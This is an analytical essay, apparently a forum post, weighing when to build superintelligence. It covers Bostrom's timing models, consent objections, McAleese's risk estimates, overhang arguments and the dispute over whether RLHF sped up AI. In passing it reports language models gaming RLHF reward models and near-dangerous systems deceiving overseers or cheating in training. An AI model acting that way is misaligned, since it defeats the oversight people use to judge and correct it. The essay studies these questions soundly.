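| 20% | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5% because he assumes the average person has 40 years left and everyone has the same chance of dying each year. But the death rate among people alive today starts low and rises as they age, so his figure overstates how many would die during a short delay. That can make launching now look better when waiting is better. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 25% to 10%. Launching now gives people a 75% chance of surviving to benefit. Waiting gives them about 83% if 0.75% die each year, but only 70% at Bostrom's rate.

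Both columns assume that AI would end most deaths. A fixed lag between the launch and the cures makes little difference, since delaying the launch would push the cures back by the same amount. How long people would live afterwards matters more. If an 85-year-old and a child would both have lived for centuries, they lose about equally by dying before they get the cures. If AI added only a decade or two to a normal life, extinction would take far more from the child than delay takes from the 85-year-old, and a smaller cut in risk would justify waiting. Progress in medicine without advanced AI would also reduce what people lose by waiting. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that delay lowers the risk, and whether it does is a separate dispute.

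### The case for counting AI's benefits

Matthew Barnett, who calls his view on AI unusual within effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), argues that developing AI quickly deserves moral weight alongside safety. Many of his relatives could be spared illness or death if AI sped up medical research, and most other people are in the same position. He notes that economics and politics normally give substantial weight to people who exist now. On this view, a company such as Anthropic, which pursues both speed and safety, can look like a force for good, particularly to anyone who thinks the risk is low or that delay would barely reduce it.

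Barnett also cares about future people, but he thinks nobody has much reliable insight into which actions now would make the world better in millions of years. He therefore finds the long-term case for delay weak and the case for helping living people fairly strong. He gives weight to both, and favors helping living people because that case is stronger.

One reply is that a few years hardly matter if an aligned AI would bring a million good years. A one-percentage-point cut in risk would then be worth 10,000 years, against perhaps two years of delay. Barnett can answer that this depends on knowing that delay cuts the risk. But even if delay were only slightly more likely to help than to harm, the size of the future could still make it the better choice. Barnett's position is stronger if people can't tell whether delay is more likely to help or to harm.

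Other critics object to the break-even rate as a general rule. A society that accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Supporters of faster development can reply that AI is a single gamble, since a successful launch would leave few similar trade-offs to make. That is plausible if one launch determines the outcome, but less so if each new generation of models brings a new risk.

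Concern for living people can also favour slowing AI development. Someone who puts the current risk at 30%, and thinks a few years' delay for careful work could halve it, should want the delay even if they give no weight to future generations.

### Bostrom's case for launching sooner

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised readers who knew him for *Astronomical Waste*, because he sets aside future generations and asks when superintelligence would best serve people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

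In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. These limits are the points at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom doesn't base a policy recommendation on them.

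In a second model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Annual reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
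| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths if safety research is slow, because it reduces the risk too little, and only a short wait is needed if research is fast. The remaining risk can be high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year, the best time to launch under the paper's formula is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still almost 19%. Actual death rates are lower than 2.5% at first, so using them would make the best delays longer.

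The results also depend heavily on how much people value distant years. With a starting risk of 50% and a reduction of 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people discount future years of life at 3% annually, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He is more confident that long waits are best only in a narrow range of cases, and that a pause is most valuable just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence and before they deploy it widely. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would usually shorten the best wait.

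Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticized it for counting only benefits to the living. One argued that by this reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality. The commenter added that people alive today care whether humanity continues, so an analysis of their interests can't leave this out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible outlook. He also thinks governments act more as if they were benefiting their current citizens than all possible future people, since they spend much less on preventing climate change than on amenities for the living.

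People's stated opinions give some support to each side. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That suggests that most people don't share the values expressed in *Astronomical Waste*, but it doesn't show that they would accept a 19% chance of extinction in return for much longer lives.

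In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. But the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants, so anyone who gives future people any weight should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse. If the future is as large as Bostrom earlier estimated, a little concern for it is enough to reverse the conclusion of the person-affecting case for high risks.

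### Imposing the risk without consent

These calculations all concern how good an outcome would be, but they don't settle who may take the gamble. Häggström imagines you in the back of a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström thinks Sam Altman asked few people, if any, before exposing eight billion to the risks of OpenAI's models.

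The comparison understates the benefits of AI, since curing disease is worth far more than five minutes. Häggström accepts this, but the number of lives at stake is also much larger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. The objection holds even when the gamble is a good one. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life.

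People differ greatly in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, and called this limit a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release. Thirty-five releases at 2% each would give humanity about an even chance of dying out. There is also no obvious reason why Aaronson's limit, or any chief executive's, should bind everyone else. Developers may be a poor guide to what humanity should accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

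However, medical consent doesn't transfer easily to a whole society. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could block any large project, and Häggström accepts that this would halt technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not mention consent. A commenter made a related complaint, that the paper's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient can still make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs helps whoever has to make it.

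Supporters of speed can point out that delay also harms people who didn't consent to it. A dying patient who wants to take the risk loses the chance if the majority votes to wait. But failing to provide a cure is importantly different from exposing somebody to a new danger, and most people's moral judgements reflect this. Barnett says he doesn't find the distinction between causing harm and allowing it very compelling, which helps explain why he gives the consent objection so little weight.

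A company that really lowers the total risk is easier to defend, since people might well have agreed to its presence if anyone had asked them. But lowering the risk doesn't give the company authority to decide how much of the remaining risk everyone else must bear.

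## Whether reaching advanced AI sooner raises or lowers the risk

Bostrom's waiting times are based on the assumption that the risk falls while developers wait, but it might not. A delay gives alignment researchers more time, but other disasters could happen in the meantime, and whoever finally builds dangerous AI may have far more computing power to run it on.

To judge an action that speeds AI up, an assessor needs to know how much the risk changes for each year that advanced AI arrives sooner:

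*risk per year of acceleration = existential risk if advanced AI arrives a year sooner − existential risk if it arrives on schedule*

If existential risk rises with each year sooner that advanced AI arrives, speeding it up is more dangerous. Multiplying the change in risk per year by the number of years an action brings advanced AI forward gives the action's effect through timing alone. At 1.2 percentage points per year, for example, a company that brings advanced AI forward by a month adds 0.1 percentage points, before counting any effect on who builds it or how carefully. The risk estimates for earlier and later arrival both have to include existential risk from every source, because one argument for speed is that AI could protect people from other dangers.

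### What an extra year would bring

The most obvious benefit of delaying advanced AI by a year is another year of alignment research. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects this research to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the methods its builders will use. The number of researchers has also been growing, so more work gets done in a later year than in an earlier one. But researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so each further year may achieve less.

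Governments could use a delay to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another. They might also see more accidents with weaker systems, which would make the danger easier to believe in. But waiting doesn't produce warning signs if nobody trains better models in the meantime. Ten more years could also bring a war between great powers instead of a treaty. McAleese thinks such a war could raise the risk from AI even if it came nowhere near killing everyone, since hostile states would race for new technology and find it harder to agree on limits.

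One argument for speed is that an aligned superintelligence might prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so each year without one is another year of exposure to them. Reaching advanced AI sooner might also mean that fewer organisations build it, because only a few rich companies or states can afford the hardware when a dangerous system first becomes possible. As chips get cheaper, smaller organisations can afford it too. McAleese expects these to be less visible to regulators and less able to pay for safety teams, and thinks that having more of them would make agreements harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build a superintelligence.

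Slower chip progress would also keep the number of AI developers small, without leaving alignment researchers less time. McAleese thinks it might be the better option, though hard to achieve because chip manufacturers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. The worry about extra competitors therefore supports restricting hardware at least as strongly as it supports building AI sooner.

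### McAleese's model

McAleese compares how delaying advanced AI would affect the risk from AI with how it would affect all other existential risks. He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese assumes that an aligned first superintelligence would be powerful enough to end all the other risks.

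McAleese then estimates how dangerous superintelligence would have been if somebody had built it in 2022. He thinks the chance of catastrophe could have been 90% or more with no alignment work. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over the whole century at 10%, allowing for a serious effort to reduce it. McAleese picks 50%, between the two, and guesses that each year of alignment work removes about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

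Ord also estimates other existential risks. He puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. He considers new technologies much more dangerous, giving 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks. Together, these three come to about 8% this century.

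| Source of existential risk | Effect of delaying superintelligence by one year |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | 1 point lower |
| Natural disasters | 0.0001 points higher |
| All state risks, including nuclear war and climate change | 0.003 points higher |
| Engineered pandemics and other new dangers | 0.08 points higher, if the 8% is spread evenly over the century |

If state risks were the only other danger, delaying advanced AI would be much safer, because a year of alignment work removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. McAleese says humanity could in that case wait 1,000 years without state risks building up significantly.

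McAleese is much less sure once he includes the risks from new technologies. He says that his guess for alignment progress only needs to be within a factor of ten of the truth, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That margin is reasonable for a comparison with asteroids, but it is too wide for one with other technologies, which add 0.08 points of risk. An error within the range he accepts could mean that a year of alignment work removes only 0.1 points, which is almost the same amount.

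The risk from a new technology may also come all at once. Suppose engineered pandemics will pose their entire 1-in-30 risk in 2040 and superintelligence will arrive in 2041, when on McAleese's figures it would carry a 31% risk. Humanity would face both dangers, for a combined risk of 33.3%. If developers brought superintelligence forward to 2039, it would carry a 33% risk, but an aligned system could then prevent the pandemics. The two years of acceleration would lower the total risk by a third of a percentage point. A third year would raise it above the original 33.3%. So developing superintelligence before another dangerous technology arrives can reduce the total risk, but only if a short acceleration is enough.

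McAleese's numbers for AI aren't very consistent. If the risk started at 50% in 2022 and fell by one percentage point a year, it would still be 32% in 2040, around when the forecasters he cites expected human-level AI, and would not reach Ord's 10% until 2062. Either alignment work has to go much faster than he guesses or Ord was too optimistic.

McAleese concludes that neither speeding AI up nor slowing it down is very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios. Speeding it up could leave too little time for alignment. Slowing it down could let other risks accumulate or leave a stock of cheap hardware. He prefers safety research, work on other existential risks and preserving peace. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones, which would let humanity delay AI without first facing risks such as engineered pandemics.

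### What an overhang is

An overhang is unused potential that somebody could later exploit in a sudden jump. A hardware overhang exists when computing power is plentiful and cheap but nobody yet knows how to build dangerous AI with it. Whoever works it out can immediately run the system on a huge scale. An algorithmic overhang exists when existing hardware and models could do much more with better methods. An investment overhang exists when developers spend far less than they could raise if the technology's value became obvious.

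Some measured evidence suggests that an algorithmic overhang can be large. OpenAI found that people hired to rate answers preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually make it more capable.) Better training therefore improved the ratings more than making the model over 100 times larger. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now criticises the part that safety researchers played in advancing AI, cites this result in *What just happened?* (2026). He accepts that the true gain could be much smaller, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters. Their preferences also don't show how well either model would do at dangerous tasks.

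Better methods can also take a long time to spread. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then trained their models to write out their reasoning, and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture thinks the delay was good because it slowed progress.

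### Christiano's argument for using up the easy gains

While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Critics said this work made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replied in part that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang.

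He expects the great majority of useful safety research to happen once researchers have systems close to posing a real risk, because those systems can deceive their overseers or cheat in training, and researchers can study how they do it. So it matters a great deal how long the world has such systems before it has lethal ones.

How long the dangerous period lasts depends on how fast AI progresses during it, and progress will be faster if many easy gains are left. If people have underestimated AI for years, they will rush into the field when they discover their mistake. If developers have spent little, they can quickly spend much more. Progress now uses up some of these gains, so the world reaches the dangerous period sooner but spends longer in it. Christiano would therefore prefer that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since increasing spending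 tenfold is much harder from the higher starting point.

For example, suppose that from 2026 there would normally be eight years of ordinary progress, then two years with nearly dangerous systems before lethal ones arrive. A new technique changes this to six years followed by three. Humanity loses a year overall but gains a year with the nearly dangerous systems, which are the most informative to study. The technique helps if a year of research in the later period is worth more than two in the earlier one. If it instead makes both the nearly dangerous and the lethal systems arrive two years sooner, it only removes two years of preparation.

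Christiano thinks overhangs cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. His main argument for working on RLHF is that it helped researchers study harder alignment problems.

He takes a similar view of AI agents that use language models to carry out tasks in many steps. If these agents are weak only because people have invested little in them, he says, this leaves "dry tinder" for rapid progress later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues that publishing what current systems can and can't do significantly reduces the risk, even if it attracts investment. But he was ambivalent about improving the agents and strongly discouraged people from doing so as a way to improve safety.

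### Is a plausible argument enough?

Conjecture published its objections a few weeks after Christiano's essay on RLHF. It argues that nobody can separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities, since finding out what a model can do also gives developers something to build on. It also argues that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe to add to which models. A technique that is harmless with GPT-3 may be dangerous with a later system, and if developers learn it early, they will build it into that system from the start.

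Christiano could accept much of this. He already agrees that using up easy gains advances capabilities, but he claims that the slower progress afterwards makes up for most of the harm. Conjecture needs to show that early discoveries make later progress faster.

It tries to do this with a graph of exponential growth, in which a small early improvement leads to a large difference in capabilities later. The graph is hypothetical and has no numbers. If capability doubles every year, a one-off 1% improvement leaves AI 1% more capable at every later date, so the absolute gap grows. But this brings the first lethal system forward by only about five days, whether the improvement comes in 2023 or 2033. Bringing that system forward by a year would take a one-off doubling of capability.

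Conjecture's concern is much stronger if early success draws in money and researchers and so raises the growth rate itself. If a lethal system is ten doublings away, going from 1 doubling a year to 1.1 brings it forward by about eleven months. The overhang argument assumes roughly the opposite, that progress now slows later growth.

Conjecture also thinks the case for advancing capabilities should be overwhelming, not just plausible. Capabilities work brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find arguments for it more quickly than arguments against it. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone.

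I think Conjecture is right to want more evidence from people who profit from the conclusion. But their incentives don't show that the conclusion is false. People who want a slowdown also need evidence that it won't lead to faster, more dangerous progress later. Conjecture's rule makes most sense if you already expect acceleration to do harm, as Conjecture does.

### The bottleneck that is always somewhere else

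Using up one kind of easy gain slows later progress only if something else is still in short supply. Ngo argues that people who wanted to speed up a particular input rarely checked whether something else was. In his view, whichever input they favoured, they assumed that some other bottleneck would keep it from making much difference in the long run, which he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps".

Christiano's arguments covered investment, public understanding of AI and the methods for getting more out of models. Other people concerned about AI risk have worked on American visas for AI researchers or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. If all of these efforts succeed, hardly anything will be left to slow AI down later. Ngo assumes by default that progress takes time, so people who start earlier get further. He notes that Christiano himself has argued that AI will gradually speed up its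 own development, which suggests that early progress should compound.

Ngo doesn't claim to know that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. He thinks that people can't reliably work out such large counterfactuals, and that the overhang argument made it easy for them to justify what they already wanted to do.

One of the commenters who defended the argument on Ngo's essay pointed out that Ngo compares progress at the same date, whereas the argument concerns progress at the same level of capability. AI could be more advanced in every future year and still improve more slowly as it became dangerous, because it would reach that point when the world had fewer chips. This answers Ngo's simple model well, but whether the world would have fewer chips depends on why companies make them.

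Another commenter doubted that the useful period would get any longer. They expected companies to work on obvious safety problems once their systems cause trouble, and to have about the same amount of time to do so whether the trouble starts in 2026 or 2030. On this view, an earlier start mainly removes years in which people could have worked on less obvious problems that companies have little reason to solve, as in the earlier example where both dates come two years sooner.

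### Which bottlenecks matter now

Chips were the best remaining candidate for a bottleneck, because their supply is hard to increase quickly. Ngo thinks the AI boom has weakened this defence too. AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Ngo also recalls Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms could relieve a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware.

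These figures support part of Christiano's prediction. Spending is already so high that developers will find it much harder to increase it tenfold again, so the investment overhang is probably smaller than it was in 2023. But unlike spending on a training run, spending on a chip factory adds to the supply of chips for years, so much of the money that reduced the investment overhang also added to a hardware overhang.

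One commenter thinks chip production is already at the limit of current manufacturing technology. If so, more investment will mostly raise chip prices for now, and better algorithms are the quicker way to advance AI. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so investment that can't speed AI up much this year could still do so several years from now.

Hardware would have become cheaper even without an AI boom. If the cost of computing halves every two years, computing costs a quarter as much after a four-year delay. One commenter, who once found the hardware argument extremely convincing, now doubts that four more years of falling prices would have made later progress much faster. A defender of the argument replied that the boom would have come whenever the race started, and that companies would have built up hardware even faster if it had started later. The defender admitted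 that nobody had quantified this, and that accurate estimates could change the conclusion.

Software may now be the biggest problem for the hardware argument. Some researchers expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that capabilities jump without more chips. If that happens, a shortage of chips won't create the slow period on which the argument depends. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he thinks people who do can't also justify past acceleration as a way to use up spare hardware. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on supervising AI systems, defended much of the research Ngo criticises but agreed that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

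Software progress still needs hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas. If experiments were the only limit, a world with a quarter of the chips would take four times as long, so six months of explosive progress would take two years. On this view, it is still better for AI to start improving itself while chips are scarce. According to a commenter who made this argument, Christiano had already considered AI that automates both safety and capabilities research, and thought this possibility didn't favour either side of the overhang argument.

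*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the need to train new models from scratch as factors that could slow software-driven progress, but treats none of them as decisive. Progress could therefore speed up dramatically just as new dangers appear and existing alignment techniques stop working.

The timing of the hardware boom makes this worse. One commenter expects AI to begin improving itself in the next two or three years, when investment in hardware is likely to be growing fastest. If so, earlier efforts to use up spare hardware came at almost the worst time, because the software explosion would have a rapidly growing supply of chips. The defenders' argument works only if acceleration leaves AI with fewer chips when it starts improving itself, and a boom that AI's success helped fund probably gives it more.

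### Putting a number on it

McAleese's figures can be combined into an estimate. If reaching advanced AI a year sooner adds one percentage point of AI risk and avoids 0.08 points of risk from other dangers, it raises total risk by about 0.9 points. That is above the break-even rate for people alive today, which is 0.4 points per year of acceleration when the starting risk is 50%. But the estimate leaves out overhangs and extra competitors, and the one point is McAleese's guess. Bostrom tries rates at which AI risk falls by 1% to 50% of its level each year. With a starting risk of 20%, those rates would replace the one point with 0.2 to 10 points in the first year.

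An assessor also has to estimate how much sooner an action makes advanced AI arrive. Christiano wildly guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days, while estimates for the release of ChatGPT run to weeks. At 0.9 percentage points of risk a year, three days add about 0.007 points, or roughly 590,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. Christiano also guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI. If each of them brought powerful AI forward by three days and the effects added up, together they brought it forward by about ten months. Conjecture has this kind of total in mind when it warns alignment researchers against treating their own contributions as negligible.

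Christiano would object to treating every lost year as equally harmful. He notes that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. Acceleration that shortens only this early period leaves the most productive research time intact, but it does much more harm if it shortens the period when systems are nearly dangerous.

An extra year of alignment work would probably reduce the risk more now than it would have in 2018, because there are more safety researchers and they have better models to study. If two extra years cut the risk from 20% to 15%, for instance, that would be 2.5 percentage points per year, nearly three times the estimate from McAleese's figures.

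## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which brings in money and leads to dangerous systems being built sooner. That leaves less time for alignment work. Such research is worth doing only if it lowers the risk by more than the lost time raises it.

*Differential progress* means advancing safety knowledge faster than dangerous capability. Whether research achieves this depends on how much people know about safety when AI reaches a given level of capability, not on how much they know by a given date. A researcher who speeds up both kinds of work may leave the world with better safety methods in 2030 than it would otherwise have had, but with worse ones when the first lethal system is switched on, because that system would arrive sooner.

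### Measuring the balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to measure how much any new method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities. The safety metric might be a model's ability to notice inputs unlike anything in its training. For general capabilities, they suggest stand-ins such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games. A method that improves safety without improving general capabilities clearly helps. If it improves both, it has what they call a capabilities externality, and its overall effect is unclear, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and the most cautious researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities as far as possible.

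Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of anomaly detection shows why measurement matters. More accurate image models also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so someone who announces a better anomaly detector may simply have built a more accurate model. But the two researchers found that some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much.

Work that makes AI safer often also makes it more capable. Giving an agent a better model of the world, for example, improves its capabilities and makes it less likely to cause accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being confident only when you're likely to be right) and honesty, and greater accuracy is a capability. They make a similar point about training models on people's preferences. People prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains for those preferences may get a smarter model and describe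 the improvement as alignment.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems that matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field will supply better models anyway. That reply works only if the people supplying the models aren't mostly safety researchers.

Their test can also miss techniques that speed up AI development a great deal. A technique can leave every benchmark score unchanged but turn a model that few people would pay for into a product. Critics say this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

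### How RLHF works and why Christiano defends it

After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If you ask it for a recipe, it may write the personal story that a food blogger would put before one. To train it to answer requests, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They have people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes many more answers, and the developers use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to shift it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, which are themselves only a rough guide to what is true or useful. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls the reward model "just a vibe check"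 and says a language model soon learns to game it.

An AI that pleases its judges without doing what they want is a small version of what alignment researchers fear. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards *scalable oversight*, which means ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Sam Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight, thinks it was right to start with RLHF, the simpler method. If debate seemed to work and nobody had tried RLHF, researchers couldn't tell whether the debate had helped or whether human judgements alone would have done as well.

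In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano adds that the engineering skills from this work carry over to later alignment methods, even very different ones. He thinks the alternative would be an alignment community that avoids any problem whose solution makes AI useful and struggles to put its own ideas into practice. He also argues that RLHF made little difference to profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. He thinks that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it.

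Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He saw RLHF as about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought developers would have had great trouble writing enough example conversations to get the same result by imitation, and even more trouble stopping the chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was much weaker underlying models.

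### Was RLHF necessary for a usable chatbot?

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two models that OpenAI offered to software developers in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, it used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said that side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. One user who had run small Turing tests on 002 was unimpressed, and found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the day it came out. But OpenAI had built ChatGPT for conversation, so the two models differed in more than their training method. The two davinci models may also have learned from different data. Because 002 already relied on people's ratings, comparing it with 003 gives some evidence about the reinforcement-learning step but very little about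 human feedback as a whole.

Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?*, puts more weight on OpenAI's finding that raters preferred its small RLHF-trained model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He adds in brackets that the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning (imitation training). If so, the finding is strong evidence against Christiano. But the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only "a 175B GPT‑3 model". If that was GPT-3 without supervised fine-tuning, the finding shows only that RLHF is better than no fine-tuning, which Christiano never denied.

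A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the same problem. He said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," but this compares RLHF with raw networks, not with imitation.

Habryka's best evidence is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which gave some unhinged replies. Habryka thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and got a product it couldn't sell. Settling the dispute requires this kind of comparison, but Habryka was guessing as an outsider about how Sydney was trained, and a rushed launch could also explain the bad behaviour.

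Some kind of human feedback clearly mattered a great deal. The evidence that developers needed reinforcement learning in particular is weaker and comes mostly from one badly behaved chatbot. If Christiano is right that imitation would have worked, someone would still have had to collect the conversations and make the product safe enough to release. RLHF's effect on timelines through ChatGPT then depends on how long that work would have taken. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and on that estimate RLHF's effect through ChatGPT can't be larger than that.

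Christiano and Habryka also disagree about who else would have done the work. When Christiano pointed out that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too. So Schulman's involvement doesn't show that people with no interest in safety would have built it.

### Ngo's history of the three companies

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that people who called themselves alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research became mostly meaningless as a result.

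At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing in part that alignment research needed better models. Irving supported him, and later recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided "let's just make the language models stronger". By 2021 Schulman was leading WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

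DeepMind's leaders mostly believed that an AI needed something like a body in a virtual world to become generally intelligent, and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. That changed after Irving joined from OpenAI. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presents the work as an improvement in alignment, but Ngo says it was important for Gemini, Google's later line of commercial models.

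Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo finds this absurd because, he says, Anthropic had to invent the assistant first, rather than making an existing one more helpful and honest.

Safety researchers were therefore deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team reasoned that someone else would have built such a system if they hadn't, though he doesn't remember clearly. But the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety-minded researchers, who could make the same excuse by pointing to OpenAI. Each group's contribution can look small because the others are contributing too, as with the three developers who each add 2.88 points to an 89% risk.

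Ngo originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He retracted the claim after commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo also notes that Christiano says he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, although the journalist Sebastian Mallaby lists him among those who did. Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fierce critic of AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper that applied RLHF to summarising text, mainly because it measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

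### How much the history proves

Safety researchers did much of the work, but the history doesn't show how much later it would have happened without them. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and GPT-1 was mainly a project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI, not of its alignment researchers. Ngo himself rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could have come only from OpenAI.

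Several commenters wanted him to weigh the harm against the good. The people he criticises mostly accepted that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm, so showing that they sped it up doesn't refute them. Marks listed three benefits: today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can check, and they are somewhat useful for investigating other models' behaviour. He thinks all three could easily have turned out worse. He also thinks any real progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults.

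Ngo agreed that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of that to luck. He also declined to estimate the net effect, because he distrusts everyone's estimates of such large counterfactuals, including his own. His distrust is a good reason for caution about Christiano's defence. But without an estimate, Ngo's history supports only distrusting these researchers' reasoning, not concluding that they raised the risk.

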